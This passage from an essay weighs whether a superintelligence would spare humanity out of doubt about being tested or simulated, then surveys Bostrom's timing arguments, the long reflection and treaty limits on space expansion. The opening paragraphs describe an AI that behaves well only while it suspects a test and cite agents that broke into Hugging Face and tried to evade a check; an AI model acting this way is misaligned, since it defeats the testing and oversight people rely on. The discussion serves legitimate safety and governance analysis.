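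The AI might also never resolve its doubt about whether it is in a simulation. If no observation could distinguish a good simulation from reality, the AI would learn nothing by waiting, so waiting would have no option value. It could still spare people in case it was being watched, but it would then have to give up Earth's matter permanently instead of for a thousand years.

An ordinary test by developers is much easier to see through. Developers can fake a company's computer network, but they would struggle to fake a working mine on Mercury well enough to fool an AI smarter than they are. An AI that behaved well only because it suspected a test could keep behaving well until a test no longer seemed plausible. Suspecting a test also doesn't always make an AI behave well. The agents that broke into Hugging Face expected a check on their methods and tried to get past it.

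Where this doubt does work, it protects living people better than the other two. Someone testing how an AI treats humans would presumably fail one that scanned and killed them. Resisting people might also fail the test, so the AI would have a reason to tolerate some danger from them.

### What Bostrom's "Astronomical Waste" implies

If people kept control of a superintelligence, they would face the same irreversible steps, and the AI would let them act quickly. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimates how much they would lose by delaying. He assumes the Virgo Supercluster, the large group of galaxies that includes ours, has 10^13 stars. With advanced technology, each star could power 10^42 computer operations a second, and a human brain performs about 10^17. On these figures, each century of delay loses the potential for about 10^38 simulated human lives, or 10^29 a second. If only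 biological people count, and each star could support 10 billion of them, the loss is still more than 10 trillion potential lives a second.

Bostrom concludes from this that avoiding extinction matters more than haste. Galaxies last for billions of years, and any delay people could cause would probably last years or decades, whereas extinction would lose everything. He calculates that lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. By that rule, a one-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than about one part in a billion.

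The conclusion holds for people who want to maximise the total amount of wellbeing and don't value future lives less than present ones. They have reason to favour safety, but not necessarily to preserve Earth. Bostrom's figures imply that a star could support a thousand trillion times as many simulated people as biological ones. Anyone who valued all those lives equally would eventually have a reason to want Earth's sunlight for computers. They would also have an unusually clear reason to wait first, because further study might show whether simulated minds are conscious.

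Bostrom also considers people who care only about those who already exist. In their view, extinction would be a disaster comparable in scale to world poverty, because the six billion people then alive would each lose about 40 years of life. But they might also hope that new medicine would let existing people live long enough to enjoy the resources of space. They have to balance safety against speed, because everyone alive today will die if the delay is long enough.

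### Launching an AI and settling space are separate decisions

Bostrom returned to the interests of living people in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He assumes that they have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. If it could give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. Launching it at once, with a chance *x* that it kills everyone, increases life expectancy if:

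(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any risk below 97%, but that threshold depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the 40, the threshold would be 33%.

That calculation compares launching now with never launching. When Bostrom lets people choose the date, the best delay is usually a few years, though it becomes much longer if the initial risk is very high and safety research is slow. In many of his scenarios, people do best by developing the system quickly and then pausing for a few months or years before fully deploying it, an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He expects safety research to progress fastest once researchers can study the actual system.

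One version of the model includes safety tests. The system fails each test with a probability equal to its current risk of catastrophe, so the tests can identify a very dangerous system but can't reliably tell a 10% risk from a 20% one. The best plan is then to launch early if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing, with no fixed date. Here the option value comes from being able to delay the AI itself, and it exists only if whoever is in charge would actually stop after a bad result.

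The mathematician Olle Häggström considers Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* a case for rushing, and in *Full speed ahead* he calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom's model leaves out a great deal, including future generations, aliens and simulations. In a reply that is evidently his, posted in the paper's online discussion, Bostrom says he wouldn't argue that looking only at existing people is the correct approach, or the one he would endorse overall.

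Even someone who fully accepts Bostrom's argument about when to launch a superintelligence has little reason to hurry into space. The extra centuries of life come from medicine, which doesn't need a Dyson swarm or a probe to another galaxy. People could launch a superintelligence at the best time according to Bostrom's model, cure ageing, and still leave the planets and stars alone for a thousand years. Those now living would lose very little by waiting, unless the benefit they got from astronomical resources kept growing with the amount available.

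### A long reflection before settling space

Toby Ord and William MacAskill have proposed a "long reflection", in which humanity makes itself safe and then works out what it values before doing anything irreversible on a large scale. MacAskill has suggested that perhaps 10 billion people might debate these questions for 10,000 years. His reason is that people in the past were confident about moral views that now look terrible, such as Aristotle's defence of slavery, and we are probably making similar mistakes.

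A delay of ten thousand years would put about two millionths of the reachable galaxies out of reach. By Bostrom's rule, the delay is worthwhile if it raises the chance of a good future by more than a thousandth of a percentage point. In terms of expected gains and losses, the case for waiting to reflect is therefore very strong. Its critics mostly doubt that anyone could carry out such a wait.

One problem with waiting is that some people would lose by it. About 170,000 people die every day. If the reflection held back medicine as well as space travel, around 620 billion people would die during it at that rate. MacAskill's version avoids this by assuming technology far beyond today's, but then some of the biggest decisions have to be made before the reflection starts. Stocker argues that removing the risk of nuclear war might take a world government, and that few people would keep up a project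 lasting 500 generations unless they could live to see the end. Whether to have a world government or very long lives is the sort of question the reflection is supposed to consider.

This objection is right that nobody could preserve a perfectly open future, but it is weaker against the more limited aim of postponing the steps that are hardest to undo. A world government can fall and a law can change, but nobody can put a dismantled planet back as it was. People could settle some questions early and still postpone steps of that kind.

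Waiting might also never produce certainty or agreement about the best future. Stocker borrows the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's idea that good ways of life can be incompatible, so that no single best future exists. He also suspects that moral philosophy depends on the circumstances of the people doing it, in which case more time and computing power might not help much.

But people don't need full agreement to learn something useful. They might discover that nearly everyone would regret a particular step, or that different groups could each have their own galaxies. Option value also implies that people should stop reflecting once they expect to gain less from another year of thought than they would lose from another year of delay. A superintelligent adviser might help them reach that point much sooner. Stocker considers whether a sufficiently powerful computer could finish the reflection in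 days, and replies that building the computer would itself involve irreversible choices.

Rivals are probably the most serious obstacle to waiting. A single group that launched replicating probes would end the reflection for everyone. If the chance of this were one in a thousand each year, the chance of getting through 10,000 years without a launch would be less than 0.01%. For a 99% chance, the yearly risk would have to be about one in a million.

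The rewards for going first might also be large and lasting. A Forethought podcast lists early advantages in industrialising the solar system, such as scarce orbital slots and mass that doesn't have to be launched from Earth. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* adds that if star systems are easy to defend, whoever claims them first might keep them indefinitely. Expecting others to leave early would then give each group a reason to do the same.

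### Temporary limits on expansion

MacAskill has recently proposed more modest steps than 10,000 years of debate. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, he suggests delaying large-scale settlement of space and restricting claims on its resources. Countries could ban some uses, require international approval for others, or agree on norms that start to apply only when the space economy reaches 1% of the size of Earth's. A new law or treaty could also include a clause requiring international agreement for travel beyond the solar system. He thinks such a clause might meet little opposition now, because hardly anyone expects it to matter soon.

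He also wants major agreements to expire unless people renew them, perhaps after 20 years. His precedent is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global satellite communications network. It began with interim agreements, and negotiations for permanent ones started five years later. Countries other than the United States were more willing to join because the first terms were temporary. Temporary terms make sense when people expect to know more later, though a known expiry date also lets everyone prepare to race when the agreement ends.

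*Why viatopia is important* describes MacAskill's related idea of "viatopia", an intermediate state from which humanity could still reach many good futures. People might get there by postponing big decisions a little at a time. For example, a global constitutional convention could extend its deadline whenever it found another question that needed more thought. *Why viatopia is important* presents this as easier to achieve than a full long reflection, because people wouldn't have to agree in advance to wait for thousands of years.

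However, 80,000 Hours' *Space governance* warns that a serious delay may need more international agreement than is feasible, given the commercial and military interest in space. It suggests deciding in advance how to allocate property, settle disputes and restrict weapons. Barentine (2026) argues in *The Outer Space Treaty Won't Save Us From Ourselves* that the bodies that have governed space since the Cold War no longer work as intended, and Forethought notes that it is still unclear which private uses of space resources the treaty forbids.

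MacAskill replies that countries would face the same choice repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier than in a single encounter. Two governments could each add only a fixed amount of power capacity a year and watch whether the other did the same. Power stations and launch sites are hard to hide, and leaders already in power have little to gain from an economy that doubles every six months. This could work while expansion depends on large, visible projects, but it would work much less well for a 15-tonne probe that a country might need to launch only once.

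*Persistent Path-Dependence* describes a stronger arrangement in which countries build AIs whose goal is to enforce a treaty. Copies of the original AI would be kept in several places and used to check that its successors still had the same goals. Forethought considers this possible in principle if people learn to read an AI's goals from its internal workings. Such an AI could protect a long reflection from rivals, but people would have to get its goals right before the reflection began.
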